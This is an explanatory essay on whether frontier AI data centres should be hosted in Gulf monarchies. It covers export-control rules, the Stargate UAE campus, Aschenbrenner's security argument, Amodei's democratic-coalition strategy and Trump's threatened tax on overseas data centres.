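# Should Frontier AI Clusters Be Built in Autocracies? The Democratic-Coalition Argument and Its Critics

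## What is being built, where, and under which rules

The most capable AI systems are developed in a few very large data centres, and governments, companies and analysts disagree about which countries should host them. The debate has focused on the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia, both monarchies, since May 2025, when President Donald Trump announced agreements to build such data centres there. Some want the largest sites inside the United States, or at least inside an alliance of democracies, because a host government might steal what is stored on the machines, seize them or use them as leverage. Others answer that the Gulf states are dependable American partners, that safeguards can keep the risk tolerable, or that the race for a democratic lead in AI is itself a mistake. *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026), the first paper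 in a Brookings research project, asks more narrowly which kinds of computing can go to which countries, and on what conditions.

### Clusters, weights and gigawatts

Compute is shorthand for computing capacity, meaning specialised chips, most of them Nvidia's, and the electricity to run them. A frontier cluster is a site with enough linked chips to train the most capable models of its time, or to run them at large scale. In a large training run, thousands of chips work on one job and constantly exchange results, which they do best when they are close together. Splitting a cluster across several sites can therefore reduce performance. *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (The National, 2026) raises this problem about the Abu Dhabi plans described below.

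In training, a developer feeds a model vast amounts of data and adjusts billions of internal numbers, called weights, until the model performs well. The finished weights are stored as files, and anyone who copies them can run the model without having paid to train it. Inference is the use of the trained model, for example to answer a question or write software.

Companies gain by placing inference near their customers, because users notice delay, whereas training can happen almost anywhere with enough power. Inference abroad is a concern, as training is, because the same chips can generally do both jobs and any site that runs a model must hold a copy of its weights. Analysts disagree about which activity will take the larger share of future compute. Brookings notes that the International Energy Agency sees a decisive shift in energy use towards inference. The Electric Power Research Institute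 and the research group Epoch AI, however, concluded in August 2025 that the trend was unclear.

Companies measure these sites by electrical power, which is becoming harder to obtain than chips. The National cites an estimate that the UAE consumed about 173 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, an average of roughly 20 gigawatts. Data centres used about 2 per cent of that. At full load, a single one-gigawatt cluster would use more than twice as much as all those data centres combined, and a five-gigawatt campus would add about a quarter to national consumption.

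A cluster's owner, operator and host can be three different parties. The owner has paid for the buildings or the chips. The operator runs the machines and controls who can log in. The host is the state where the cluster stands, and the site falls under its courts and police and within its electricity grid, whoever owns it. *The United Arab Emirates' AI Ambitions*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, gives an early example. In late 2024 the US government reportedly licensed Nvidia chips for a data centre in the UAE that Microsoft operated. The main developer of Microsoft's AI data centres in the country was Khazna, a company in which G42, Abu Dhabi's main AI company, held 60 per cent. The US also hosts an Emirati company. Core42, the cloud and computing unit of G42, is expanding a site in New York state from 18 to 60 megawatts, according to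 the business news service EnterpriseAM.

### What "autocracy" means here

The word "autocracy" describes how a country chooses and constrains its rulers, not which countries it sides with. The V-Dem Institute at the University of Gothenburg, which draws on several thousand country experts, sorts countries into four regime types. The lowest is the closed autocracy, which has no multiparty elections for its executive and lacks basics such as free expression and free association. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) places both the UAE and Saudi Arabia in that category for 2025, along with 33 other countries, including China and Qatar.

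Freedom House, an American organisation that scores political rights and civil liberties on a combined scale of 100, rates both the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia "Not Free". Its *United Arab Emirates* (2026) gives the UAE 18 points, 5 of them from the 40 available for political rights. Seven hereditary rulers hold all executive, legislative and judicial authority there, parties are illegal, and the only national elections are limited ones for an advisory body. Freedom House's *Saudi Arabia* gives that country 9 points, 1 of them for political rights. Saudi Arabia is an absolute monarchy with no elected officials at national level.

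Nord and colleagues now class the United States as an electoral democracy. For the first time in more than fifty years, it does not qualify as a liberal democracy, a higher rank that also requires effective checks on the executive. A rule that allowed clusters only in liberal democracies would therefore exclude the country that hosts most of the world's AI compute. Neither index measures how reliably a government keeps its agreements with foreign partners, and defenders of Gulf hosting rest much of their case on that reliability.

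### The Gulf projects

The largest project is the UAE-US AI Campus, first planned as a single site of about 26 square kilometres in Abu Dhabi with up to five gigawatts of data centres. G42 leads it, and Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, controls G42. According to Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, the UAE obtained access to Nvidia's chips and other advanced American technology in return for promising to cut its AI ties with China and invest in the American data centres of Stargate, a joint venture of OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank.

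Stargate UAE is the first phase of this campus and accounts for one of its five gigawatts. News coverage often confuses the two. G42 is building the cluster with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank, and Reuters puts its cost at $30 billion. The National's *Trump's threat on AI data centres could be an opportunity* gives a similar figure, "more than $30 billion", for the whole campus. Reuters' account is more plausible, because five gigawatts of current AI hardware would cost several times that much.

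Construction of Stargate UAE began in 2025, and its first 200 megawatts are closest to running. On 9 May 2026 the UAE's ambassador in Washington, Yousef Al Otaiba, announced that the first batch of advanced chips had arrived in the country and that the 200 megawatts would come online "very soon", as Khaleej Times' *World's largest AI campus 'now under construction' in UAE* (2026) reported. Three months later Greg Jasmin, chief commercial officer of Khazna, said in Khaleej Times' *Abu Dhabi's 5GW UAE-US AI Campus stays on track despite regional conflict* (2026) that builders had enclosed two halls of 100 megawatts each and set equipment on their roofs. Installation inside was under way, and Khazna still expected to hand over capacity to customers before the end of 2026. Both men speak for parties with a stake in the project. In late October, The National reported that it was unclear how far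 the first phase had progressed. As of early December, the 200-megawatt block appears nearly finished, but no independent source has confirmed that it has started service.

The other 800 megawatts of Stargate UAE are part of the same construction project but come later. The four gigawatts after that are only planned. Some of the power projects are further along than the data halls they might supply. Two Emirati energy companies have closed the financing of a solar and battery project that should deliver one gigawatt around the clock from 2027, and a one-gigawatt gas plant specifically for data centres is under construction at Al Dhafra.

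The purpose of the campus remains somewhat open. Larry Ellison, Oracle's chairman, has described Stargate UAE as enough capacity to connect every Emirati government agency and commercial institution to the most advanced models, and Al Otaiba has spoken of serving roughly half the world's population from Abu Dhabi. Both descriptions are of inference, but they don't rule out training, and one gigawatt of tightly linked current chips would be enough for it.

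Saudi Arabia is at an earlier stage. It is working through Humain, an AI company owned by the kingdom's Public Investment Fund. In October 2026 Humain expanded its partnership with Nvidia with plans for an 84-megawatt computing project, less than a seventieth of the more than six gigawatts of data centres it aims for by 2034. In 2025 the US government gave Humain and G42 the same approval, allowing each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips.

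Across the wider region, too, about four-fifths of data-centre capacity is still only planned. The Middle East has about one gigawatt in operation, most of it built for ordinary cloud services rather than frontier AI, with 2.2 gigawatts under construction and 12 in planning, according to figures from the property firm JLL reported by EnterpriseAM. The United States hosted about three-quarters of the world's AI compute in 2025, by Epoch AI's count of the large AI clusters it could identify. For now, the dispute over the Gulf is about where the next clusters go, and hardly any existing frontier capacity is at stake.

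On 1 March 2026, after American and Israeli air strikes on Iran, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon Web Services data centres, two in the UAE and one in Bahrain. Amazon confirmed structural damage, power disruption and water damage from fire-suppression systems. Iranian state media claimed that the Revolutionary Guard had targeted the Bahrain site because it supported American military and intelligence operations. In April, Iran's armed forces released a video that named Stargate UAE as a possible target. In September, Amazon said it could not restore data that customers had stored only in one of its UAE zones.

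The strikes have changed the plans for the campus. Six people familiar with the matter told Reuters in September that the UAE was revising the five-gigawatt project, and four of them expected a network of data centres across the country instead of a single site. Officials were also considering air defences and underground halls. G42 replied that work was progressing as planned and that the specifics were under continuous review, which does not contradict the report. Dispersal would make the later phases harder to destroy in one attack, but less suitable for the largest training runs and more expensive, since each site needs its own grid connection, backup generation and cooling.

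### How a chip export licence works

The US government can influence these projects because American law controls where the chips may go. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations, which cover shipments from the United States, resales from one foreign country to another, and transfers between companies within a single foreign country.

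A company that wants to sell advanced chips first has to classify them. The regulations give each controlled product a code, and the most powerful AI chips and the servers that contain them have their own codes. The company then checks the destination. BIS sorts countries into lettered groups, including D for various kinds of concern and A:5 for close allies, and the same chip may need a licence for one group but not another. The company also has to check who the buyer is. *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements* (Wise, 2026) explains that a company headquartered in China needs a licence for advanced chips even if it wants them delivered to a data centre elsewhere. Finally, the seller has to consider how the buyer will use the chips, because some uses require a licence regardless of the country.

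If any of these answers triggers a requirement, the seller applies to BIS, and officials can approve the sale, refuse it or approve it on conditions. Bargaining centres on the conditions. CSIS recounts that before the late-2024 approval for the Microsoft-operated site, G42 had reportedly sold its holdings in Chinese technology firms, removed Huawei's equipment from its data centres and adopted strict security measures.

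A licence exception is a standing permission that lets a seller who meets published conditions ship without applying, although the licence requirement still exists. Countries in group A:5 have access to the widest set of exceptions, according to National Law Review's *US Extends EAR Enhanced Favourable Treatment to the UAE* (2026), but some controls still apply to them. BIS can also remove the licence requirement entirely for particular buyers. The UAE now has standing treatment of this kind, while Saudi Arabia depends on a licence that Washington can revoke for a specific product or user. June Park, a political economist quoted by EnterpriseAM, warns that the Saudi permission "may be ephemeral".

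The rules clearly covered the movement of chips, but until November 2026 it was unsettled whether they also covered remote access, in which a customer rents time on chips that stay in someone else's data centre. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS had earlier advised that selling computing capacity as a service fell outside its regulations because the user received no chip, software or technology.

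### The rules from August 2023 to November 2026

- August 2023: Nvidia disclosed that the US government had begun to require licences for its A100 and H100 chips for certain customers and regions, including some countries in the Middle East.
- 17 October 2023: BIS issued a rule on advanced computing items that widened the licensing of AI chips to countries in groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, 43 in all by the count in Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*. The UAE belonged to D:4 at the time.
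- January 2025: The outgoing Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing framework for AI chips.
- May 2025: The Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. In the same month Trump announced the agreements with the UAE and Saudi Arabia.
- November 2025: The United States and Saudi Arabia concluded a memorandum of understanding on AI.
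- 15 January 2026: The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) changed how officials review licence applications for certain semiconductors.
- 31 May 2026: BIS issued guidance confirming that the 2023 licence requirement follows a buyer's headquarters anywhere in the world.
- 10 July 2026: BIS issued the final rule that took the UAE out of groups D:3 and D:4 and put it in A:5.
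- 16 November 2026: BIS released an interim final rule, Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors, which restricts the renting of large amounts of computing power to Chinese and certain other companies and formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) dates its issue to 19 November, the day set for official publication.
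- 20 November 2026: Trump threatened to tax American companies that build data centres overseas.

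## The case for keeping decisive clusters on American soil

The best-known argument for keeping the largest AI clusters out of the Gulf predates the May 2025 agreements. It comes from *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays that Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published in June 2024. He thought artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost any intellectual work a person can, might arrive within three or four years. He also thought superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person, could follow quickly. Two of the essays bear directly on where companies should build clusters.

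The Situational Awareness essay *Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster* mainly forecasts how large training clusters will become. Aschenbrenner expected the largest to draw about one gigawatt in 2026, ten in 2028 and a hundred in 2030, when it would use more than a fifth of American electricity production. Developers were already searching for sites with enough power, and he had heard rumours that some were looking to the Middle East. He objected that AGI might be trained and run on these clusters, which would give whoever ruled the territory leverage over it. Someone could steal the weights and perhaps ship them to China, or the host could seize the buildings and run AGI itself. Even if neither happened, the host could benefit from the implicit threat. Aschenbrenner recalled how much the United States regretted its dependence on Middle Eastern oil in the 1970s.

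In the *Situational Awareness* essay *Lock Down the Labs*, Aschenbrenner worried most about the theft of a model that can do AI research. China could use copies of it to develop the next model, and any American lead would vanish, even if Chinese laboratories had been far behind until then. He thought a lead of a few months at that stage could mean a decisive military advantage. He also wanted a lead for safety, because a country that is one or two years ahead, rather than one or two months, can spend an extra six months making sure that a dangerous system behaves safely.

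Aschenbrenner demands the same security for inference as for training. He expects inference fleets to be much larger than training clusters and developers to run automated researchers on them, so the most valuable weights could be stolen from there too. His demand rules out a compromise in which companies train at home and serve their customers from Abu Dhabi.

He allows for such clusters in allied democracies, but only in a parenthesis, where he writes that the national interest demands that companies build them in "America (or close democratic allies)". He does not develop the exception, and other passages are in tension with it. He would rely on Japan and South Korea for chip factories, because American ones have been slow and expensive to build. But he compares putting an AGI data centre abroad with building and storing nuclear weapons abroad, and he doesn't say that a friendly host would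 make this acceptable. (The United States does keep nuclear bombs in several European NATO countries, under American guard, so even this comparison leaves some room for allies.) The most natural reading is that he prefers American soil, would tolerate an ally's, and would not accept an autocracy for any amount of Gulf money.

### The argument as four premises

Aschenbrenner writes to persuade and does not set out his argument step by step. The argument depends on four premises, and people on other sides of the dispute accept some of them and reject others.

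1. AI will be decisive. Whoever leads in it will be able to prevail over rivals, above all militarily. This premise turns the choice of a site into a question of national security, and it justifies paying more for a safer one.
2. Territory confers control. Whoever rules the land can reach the machines, whatever the contract says, and stealing weights is easier for someone with physical access. It follows that a foreign site is riskier than a domestic one. It does not yet follow that some foreign sites are worse than others.
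3. An autocrat's promise cannot be enforced. No court or parliament at home can hold the ruler to an agreement with a foreign company or government. This is what separates Abu Dhabi from Helsinki or Ottawa.
4. The power can be found at home. If so, keeping clusters out of the Gulf costs the United States little. If not, the price is fewer clusters, or later ones.

If AI turns out to be very useful but not decisive, a theft or seizure would be a serious commercial and military loss of the kind export controls already aim to prevent, and Washington could reasonably weigh that risk against what the Gulf states offer in return. *Against Aschenbrenner*, a reply posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects to the premise as rhetoric, arguing that describing AI as a matter of national survival makes the dangerous contest more likely.

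Hosting a cluster may also give a state less control over it than Aschenbrenner assumes. Encryption might protect the weights from someone with physical access to the machines, or the owner might be able to disable the chips remotely. In that case, who operates the cluster would matter more than where it is, and an American-run cluster in Abu Dhabi would be easier to justify. Aschenbrenner warns against relying on hardware encryption alone, because attackers regularly find ways around it.

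His own account of American security also weakens the premise. In 2024 he thought the leading laboratories were so careless that China hardly needed a foreign data centre to steal AI secrets. He cites an American indictment of a Google employee who copied confidential AI code by pasting it into a note-taking application and converting the notes to PDF files. A security expert told him that even after a private crash programme to improve security, China could probably still steal AGI weights if it made the theft its first priority, and that only something close to a government project would reduce the chance to single-digit percentages. Building on American soil therefore removes the danger that a foreign host seizes the cluster and makes physical access harder for foreign agents, but by itself it does little to stop hackers and disloyal staff.

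Aschenbrenner offers the least support for his claim about autocrats. He calls the rulers brutal and capricious but does not discuss how the Gulf states have kept earlier agreements. If the United States can enforce their promises, for example because they depend on it for defence and the next generation of chips, then the argument supports strict conditions rather than exclusion. The claim may also be too narrow, since elected governments break agreements too, and new ones disown what their predecessors signed. Anyone who concludes from this that no foreign promise is good enough would have to limit the clusters to American soil and drop the exception for allies.

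### Whether the power can be found at home

Aschenbrenner argues this premise in the most detail, and he relies on natural gas. A ten-gigawatt cluster would need only a few per cent of American gas production. For a hundred gigawatts he looks to the Marcellus and Utica shale around Pennsylvania, which by his figures already yielded enough gas to generate almost 150 gigawatts with ordinary generators, or 250 with more efficient combined-cycle plants. He reckons that about 1,200 new wells would supply the cluster and that 40 drilling rigs could complete them in less than a year. The number of wells looks too low, because at the output per well that he gives, 1,200 would support roughly 50 to 80 gigawatts. Correcting this adds some months of drilling but leaves his conclusion intact. The power plants would cost around $100 billion, and each could be ready in about two years. In his view, the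 remaining obstacles are self-made: environmental reviews, slow permits for transmission lines, and technology companies' own climate pledges.

Turbines have proved much scarcer than gas. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a blogger's check of Aschenbrenner's predictions two years later, puts the wait for the largest turbines at up to six years and reports that manufacturers had sold their production through 2027. Aschenbrenner had called turbines the harder part of the job, but his two-year estimate for a new plant assumed that a builder could get one.

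Aschenbrenner does not list local opposition among the obstacles. By 20 November 2026, voters had favoured limits on data centres in 53 of the 54 relevant local ballot measures, according to a Ballotpedia count cited in IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump Wants To Ban Us Firms From Building Overseas Data Centres* (2026). About three-quarters of midterm voters in one poll opposed a new data centre in their own community, according to the Associated Press in WFTV's *Trump seeks to penalize US companies that build AI data centers abroad*. Congress has moved somewhat in the direction Aschenbrenner wanted. On 19 November the Senate approved a bipartisan bill to speed up permits for power plants and transmission lines, which now goes to the House, as AP's *US tech companies that build AI data centers in other countries* reports. The bill would also make data centres pay for the energy they use and for grid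 upgrades.

Even so, the United States is still one of the quickest places to build. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) ranks it and the UAE as the two most competitive countries for data centres, largely because major projects move fastest there. But one more year of delay would drop the United States to fifth, behind the UAE, Finland, Canada and India. Delay matters this much because a running data centre earns so much that, by Carnegie's calculation, a company should be willing to pay at least double the American price of electricity to open one year sooner. Aschenbrenner therefore seems right that the United States has the resources to build these clusters, but it is doubtful that it can build them quickly enough.

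If the United States ran short of electricity, the clusters it couldn't power would go first to democratic allies with electricity to spare, rather than to the Gulf. The other three premises, as long as they hold, still rule out an autocracy. But a shortage would make the argument more uncomfortable, because if AI really is decisive, a year's delay in building clusters is also a danger and has to be weighed against the danger of a bad host.

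### Were the forecasts too fast?

A critic can accept the argument's other premises and still dispute its timetable. If AGI is a long way off, the clusters being built in Abu Dhabi are ordinary infrastructure, and their chips will be obsolete before there is a decisive AI system to run on them.

Aschenbrenner's checkable forecasts have held up fairly well so far. He predicted that models would solve a difficult benchmark of graduate-level science questions within one or two generations. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* counts this as almost exactly right: GPT-5 scored 88.4 per cent without tools, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview later reached 94.3. He also treated electricity, rather than chips, as the main constraint before that became the common view in the industry. One-gigawatt clusters, which he expected around 2026, are under construction, including Stargate UAE. His dates for AGI have not yet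 passed. High scores on science questions can't settle that forecast, because his argument depends on models that do research, which is a different skill from answering exam questions.

If AGI took ten years longer than he thought, the argument would be less urgent but would mostly still hold. The United States would have time to build power plants, improve the security of its laboratories and watch how the Gulf states behave as hosts. It could also let some clusters go abroad now and change its mind later. Reversing the decision would not be easy, because a campus outlasts its chips. The land, grid connection and power plants in Abu Dhabi would still be there when the next generation of hardware arrived, and companies would have a strong reason to install it there.

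### The economic version

In May 2025, Alasdair Phillips-Robins and Sam Winter-Levy, two fellows at the Carnegie Endowment, argued for a similar policy but relied much less on claims about superintelligence. Their Foreign Policy article, *Don't Offshore American AI to the Middle East*, appeared shortly before Trump's visit to the Gulf, when his administration was considering exporting hundreds of thousands or even millions of advanced chips to Saudi Arabia and the UAE.

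They compare such a sale with Russia's sale of Alaska to the United States in 1867 for $7.2 million, or about two cents an acre. Critics at the time thought the United States was foolish to buy it. Then geologists struck oil in 1902, and oil has since brought the state more than $180 billion in revenue. In the comparison, the United States is now in Russia's position, about to part with a strategic asset before anyone knows its full worth. The parallel is imperfect because Russia gave up the land for good, whereas chips lose most of their value within a few years and Washington can stop later shipments. But a Gulf deal could create a lasting dependence on foreign sites. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy end on that point and, like Aschenbrenner, remind readers of Middle Eastern oil.

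Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy's main economic claim is that chips are scarce. Every large AI company is trying to buy all the chips it can find, so each chip sold to a Gulf company is one fewer for an American company. This is in tension with Aschenbrenner's view that power is the tighter constraint. If American developers already have more chips than they can plug in, a sale to Abu Dhabi takes little from them. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy answer that the power shortage is largely due to regulation, which state and federal governments can fix, and that if they do not, Australia, Canada, Finland and Norway have abundant energy. The scarcity claim therefore depends on this claim about power, which is weaker for the United States than it was in May 2025, after a year and a half of turbine shortages and local resistance.

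Restricting sales to American companies would not solve the problem as they see it. If one developer uses cheap Gulf energy and Gulf capital to build faster, its competitors will feel pressure to do the same. An industry that the administration has promised to build at home would then move abroad one project at a time. They call this a race to the bottom. There are signs of this pressure. The Arab Gulf States Institute in Washington observes in *The U.S. Data Center Struggle and the Gulf Offer* (2026) that Silicon Valley is considering moving some of its computing abroad, and that Saudi Arabia and the UAE are preparing to host it.

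Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy would let American companies build some data centres in the Gulf with local partners such as G42, but would require them to keep their largest and most sophisticated operations elsewhere. Emirati companies could have enough chips to train models one generation behind the best. In return, the Gulf states would stop investing in China's AI and semiconductor industries, pass their own export-control laws, keep American and Chinese technology apart, and let American companies and officials check how and where the equipment is used. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy thought Washington could insist on these terms because China could not make enough advanced chips even for itself and had no comparable offer.

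The agreements that followed include some of what they asked for, notably the UAE's promise to cut its AI ties with China. It is less clear whether Stargate UAE stays within their size limit. The limit is relative, so a one-gigawatt cluster that is among the world's largest when it opens may look modest a few years later, once bigger ones are running in the United States. A government applying the rule would have to keep revising it.

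### Trump's threat to tax data centres abroad

On 20 November 2026 Trump, who had announced the Gulf agreements, took up a much stricter version of the argument. He told reporters at the White House that he would not allow American companies to build data centres in other countries, then said that they could but would pay "a tremendous tax". One reason he gave was that otherwise "China will take all of them", AP reported. He also wanted to avoid repeating the move of chip manufacturing overseas, which he called "very destructive to our country". He had not yet told his staff about the plan, according to WFTV, and he gave no rate, starting date or means of enforcement.

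Trump also named no legal basis for the charge. Under the US constitution Congress levies taxes, and a president can impose a charge only under a power that Congress has delegated to him. A tariff might not work because, as IBTimes UK's *Can Trump Actually Impose a 'Tremendous Tax' on US Tech Firms* (2026) points out, tariffs generally apply to imported goods, and a data centre in Finland is not an import. Earlier in 2026 the Supreme Court held, in Learning Resources v. Trump, that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act does not authorise the president to impose tariffs. The ruling closes one route he might have tried but leaves others open. An outright ban on building abroad would need its own legal basis.

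Export controls would be a surer tool, because the Commerce Department could tighten the terms on which chips leave the country. But they are awkward for this purpose, since they are lightest for close allies, which now include the UAE. New legislation looks hard to pass. Democrats won both houses in November and take control in January 2027, after a campaign in which anger about data centres hurt the Republicans.

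Trump's version excludes democracies as well as autocracies. *Trump threatens massive tax on US companies building data centers overseas* (Mollman, 2026) reports that he singled out one project, in Finland, and said his administration would not let it go ahead. He did not name Google, but the company already runs a data centre at Hamina and announced in September that it would invest €13 billion in Finland over two years, partly for purposes other than data centres. Finland is one of the four countries that Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy recommend as more reliable than the Gulf, and it is a close democratic ally in Aschenbrenner's sense.

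Without the distinction between democracies and autocracies, the security case rests only on the claim that foreign soil is dangerous, and Trump offered little support for that claim. He gave no specific evidence that a blanket ban would keep advanced computing out of Chinese hands, a problem that the remote-access rule of that same week addresses more directly. American companies would also lose foreign business under the ban, because some countries require firms to store data locally and distant servers respond more slowly. Trump's argument about jobs and revenue is more consistent, because if the aim is to keep the industry at home, a data centre in Finland is as much of a loss as one in Abu Dhabi.

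Some in the Gulf said the threat could help them. The National, an Abu Dhabi newspaper, reported that it might speed up home-grown AI development in Saudi Arabia and the UAE. David Bach, president of the Swiss business school IMD, told the paper that unpredictable American policy was a risk but also "a tremendous opportunity" for the region, since companies are looking for stable places to put their digital services. Ammar Alali runs Strataphy, a Saudi company that uses the ground to cool data centres and competes with American suppliers. He said restrictions on those suppliers would be "fantastic news for us", although he did not expect them to go that far. But the standfirst of *Trump tax threat clouds Gulf data centre outlook* (2026), in the trade magazine MEED, describes the threat as an added policy risk for a regional pipeline worth $153 billion.

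The optimistic reply is plausible for buildings and cooling, which local firms can supply, but weaker for chips. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, estimates that his company receives about 40 per cent of capital spending by the major cloud providers and about 80 per cent among other operators of AI infrastructure, so a Gulf state that builds without American partners would still fill its data centres largely with American hardware. It is unclear whether Trump's tax would apply to such a project, because he aimed it at American companies that build abroad, and G42, which leads the Abu Dhabi campus, is Emirati. The tax could therefore stop Google from building in Finland, an ally, while sparing an Emirati-owned cluster in an autocracy, which is the opposite of what anyone who shares Aschenbrenner's fears would want.

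## The case for an alliance of democracies that leads in AI

Trump's threat applies equally to Finland and Abu Dhabi. Others who share Aschenbrenner's belief that AI could decide who dominates the world want the United States to lead together with other democracies, so they see a cluster in Finland as an asset. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has developed this view at the greatest length. His company would gain from some of the policies he recommends, especially those that hold back Chinese competitors.

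Amodei set out the idea in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, which is mostly about the good AI could do in medicine and economic growth. He sees no strong reason, however, to think that AI will favour democracy, because it can help both sides in a conflict and can improve propaganda and surveillance, which help autocrats in particular. He therefore wants democracies to have the upper hand when "powerful AI" arrives. He defines powerful AI as a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, works on its own for days or weeks, and can run as millions of copies at once.

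### The entente strategy, step by step

Amodei calls his five-step plan the "entente strategy", a name he takes from a then-forthcoming paper by RAND, an American research organisation.

1. A coalition of democracies secures its supply chain, so that it can count on getting advanced chips and the machines that make them.
2. It scales quickly, which means building larger clusters and training more capable models on them.
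3. It blocks or delays its adversaries' access to chips and chip-making equipment. Together with the first two steps, this should give it a clear lead, even if only a temporary one.
4. It uses the lead as both stick and carrot. The stick is military superiority. The carrot is a share in the benefits of AI for any country that supports the coalition's efforts to promote democracy.
5. As more countries accept, the worst adversaries become isolated, until they do better by taking the same bargain. They stop competing, receive the benefits and avoid fighting a stronger opponent.

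The lead is meant to prevent autocracies from conquering or sabotaging democracies, and to limit what autocrats can do to their own people. Amodei hopes for an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed and liberal democracy seemed to have won for good. He also hopes AI will help dissidents inside autocracies by getting information past the censors and advising people on how to organise. He calls the strategy his "current guess". The physicist Max Tegmark, in *The AGI Entente Delusion*, calls it fundamentally flawed, whatever one's political preferences.

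The fifth step looks the hardest, because an adversary that gives up competing has to trust the coalition to keep sharing the benefits once the adversary can no longer enforce the deal. Aschenbrenner complained that nobody can hold autocrats to their promises, and China could say the same about a coalition with robust military superiority.

In 2024 Amodei did not discuss where the coalition should build its clusters. A Gulf monarchy could be a natural recipient of the carrot, but what it receives matters. Amodei compares the offer to Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's 1950s programme for sharing civil nuclear technology. That programme exported equipment and materials as well as benefits such as medical isotopes. India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a Canadian-supplied reactor that used American heavy water. Giving Abu Dhabi access to models that run elsewhere is like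 sending isotopes, while putting a frontier cluster there is more like sending a reactor.

### How Amodei ranks the danger from Gulf hosts

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay about the risks of AI, Amodei ranks the actors who might use AI to seize or entrench power by the severity of the threat. The Chinese Communist Party comes first, because China combines strong AI companies, an autocratic government and a high-tech surveillance state. Democracies that are competitive in AI come second, because AI weapons and surveillance need so few operators that an elected government could get round the usual checks on its army and intelligence services. Non-democratic countries with large data centres come third, and AI companies fourth.

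He considers the danger from the third group smaller than China's and different in kind. Most of these countries have no company that develops frontier models, and most are less repressive than China. Their governments could expropriate the data centres and use the AI inside for their own ends. But he argues that being able to run frontier models does not enable a country to build better ones.

In a note, Amodei also partly defends building data centres in autocracies. He thinks that those controlled by companies from democracies could help democracies compete with China, and that they pose little risk unless they are very large. On balance, he advises caution about placing very large ones in countries with weaker institutional safeguards. He doesn't say what counts as very large. Stargate UAE presumably would, since it would be among the world's largest clusters when complete, while a site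 of a few tens of megawatts for local customers presumably would not. His position is milder than Aschenbrenner's, which rules out even inference in an autocracy.

Amodei's ranking of hosts far below China depends on a gap between running AI and developing it, but by his own account that gap is narrowing. He reports that AI already writes much of Anthropic's code, and that within one or two years a model might build its successor without human help. A government that seized a large cluster with such a model on it would also gain automated researchers. It would still lack new chips and experienced engineers, so it might not keep up for long.

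The January essay gives the lead a third purpose. If democracies deny autocracies chips for a few years, they gain a buffer that they can use to build powerful AI more carefully. Amodei thinks export controls can provide a few years at most, because China will eventually make its own advanced chips.

### Terms of membership, and a slower pace

By June 2026, the proposal for a coalition included rough terms of membership. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes that members share chips and chip-making equipment freely with one another and deny them to adversaries. Members would remain sovereign but coordinate their safety rules, share AI's economic benefits, cooperate on unemployment and defend one another, including with computing capacity for classified work. The coalition would start with democracies and gradually admit "less naturally aligned" countries willing to meet its standards.

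The Gulf states would have difficulty meeting the alliance's standards. Members would have to reject AI-powered repression and adopt safeguards like those Amodei proposes for the United States. For example, courts and legislatures would have to oversee autonomous weapons, and anyone facing government action would have a right to AI as capable as the government's own. The UAE's rulers could sign such terms, but nobody in the country has the authority to enforce them against the rulers.

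American policy has reversed the order of this bargain. A month after the essay appeared, the Commerce Department moved the UAE into the export-control group for close allies. The promises Reuters lists in return are about cutting AI ties with China and investing in American data centres, and none is about surveillance at home. That may be enough for someone who mainly wants to keep China behind. But Amodei also wants to use the lead to restrain repression, and the United States has now given away much of what it could have offered the UAE in exchange for less repression.

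In January 2026 Amodei called stopping AI, or even substantially slowing it, untenable, and allowed only for a slight moderation. By September he had changed his mind. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues that companies must slow the rate at which they make models more capable, so that work on the risks can keep up. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, summarises his proposal in three stages: independent evaluators inside AI companies, then coordination among laboratories in democracies, and eventually some international coordination that includes China. Democracies would still act together, but they would agree on a slower pace instead of scaling quickly, which was the plan in 2024.

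Amodei has not dropped the contest with China. Lorenzo Falcucci, a freelance policy adviser, objects to this in a letter to The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*. He accepts that the arguments for keeping export controls may be sound, but doubts that China will negotiate with someone who calls it "authoritarian" and a "grave danger". The first reactions support him. According to Alberto, the Chinese state newspaper Global Times described the essay as an attempt to curb China's AI development and preserve American hegemony. Trump also rejected a slowdown, although Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed the proposal.

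Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but says Amodei asserts, but doesn't show, that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger. He asks which capabilities the lead would be in, how large it would be, and how a slightly better model would lead to military domination when factories, energy and alliances also matter. He also sees no reason to assume that the United States would still control AI if it became powerful enough to outweigh all of those.

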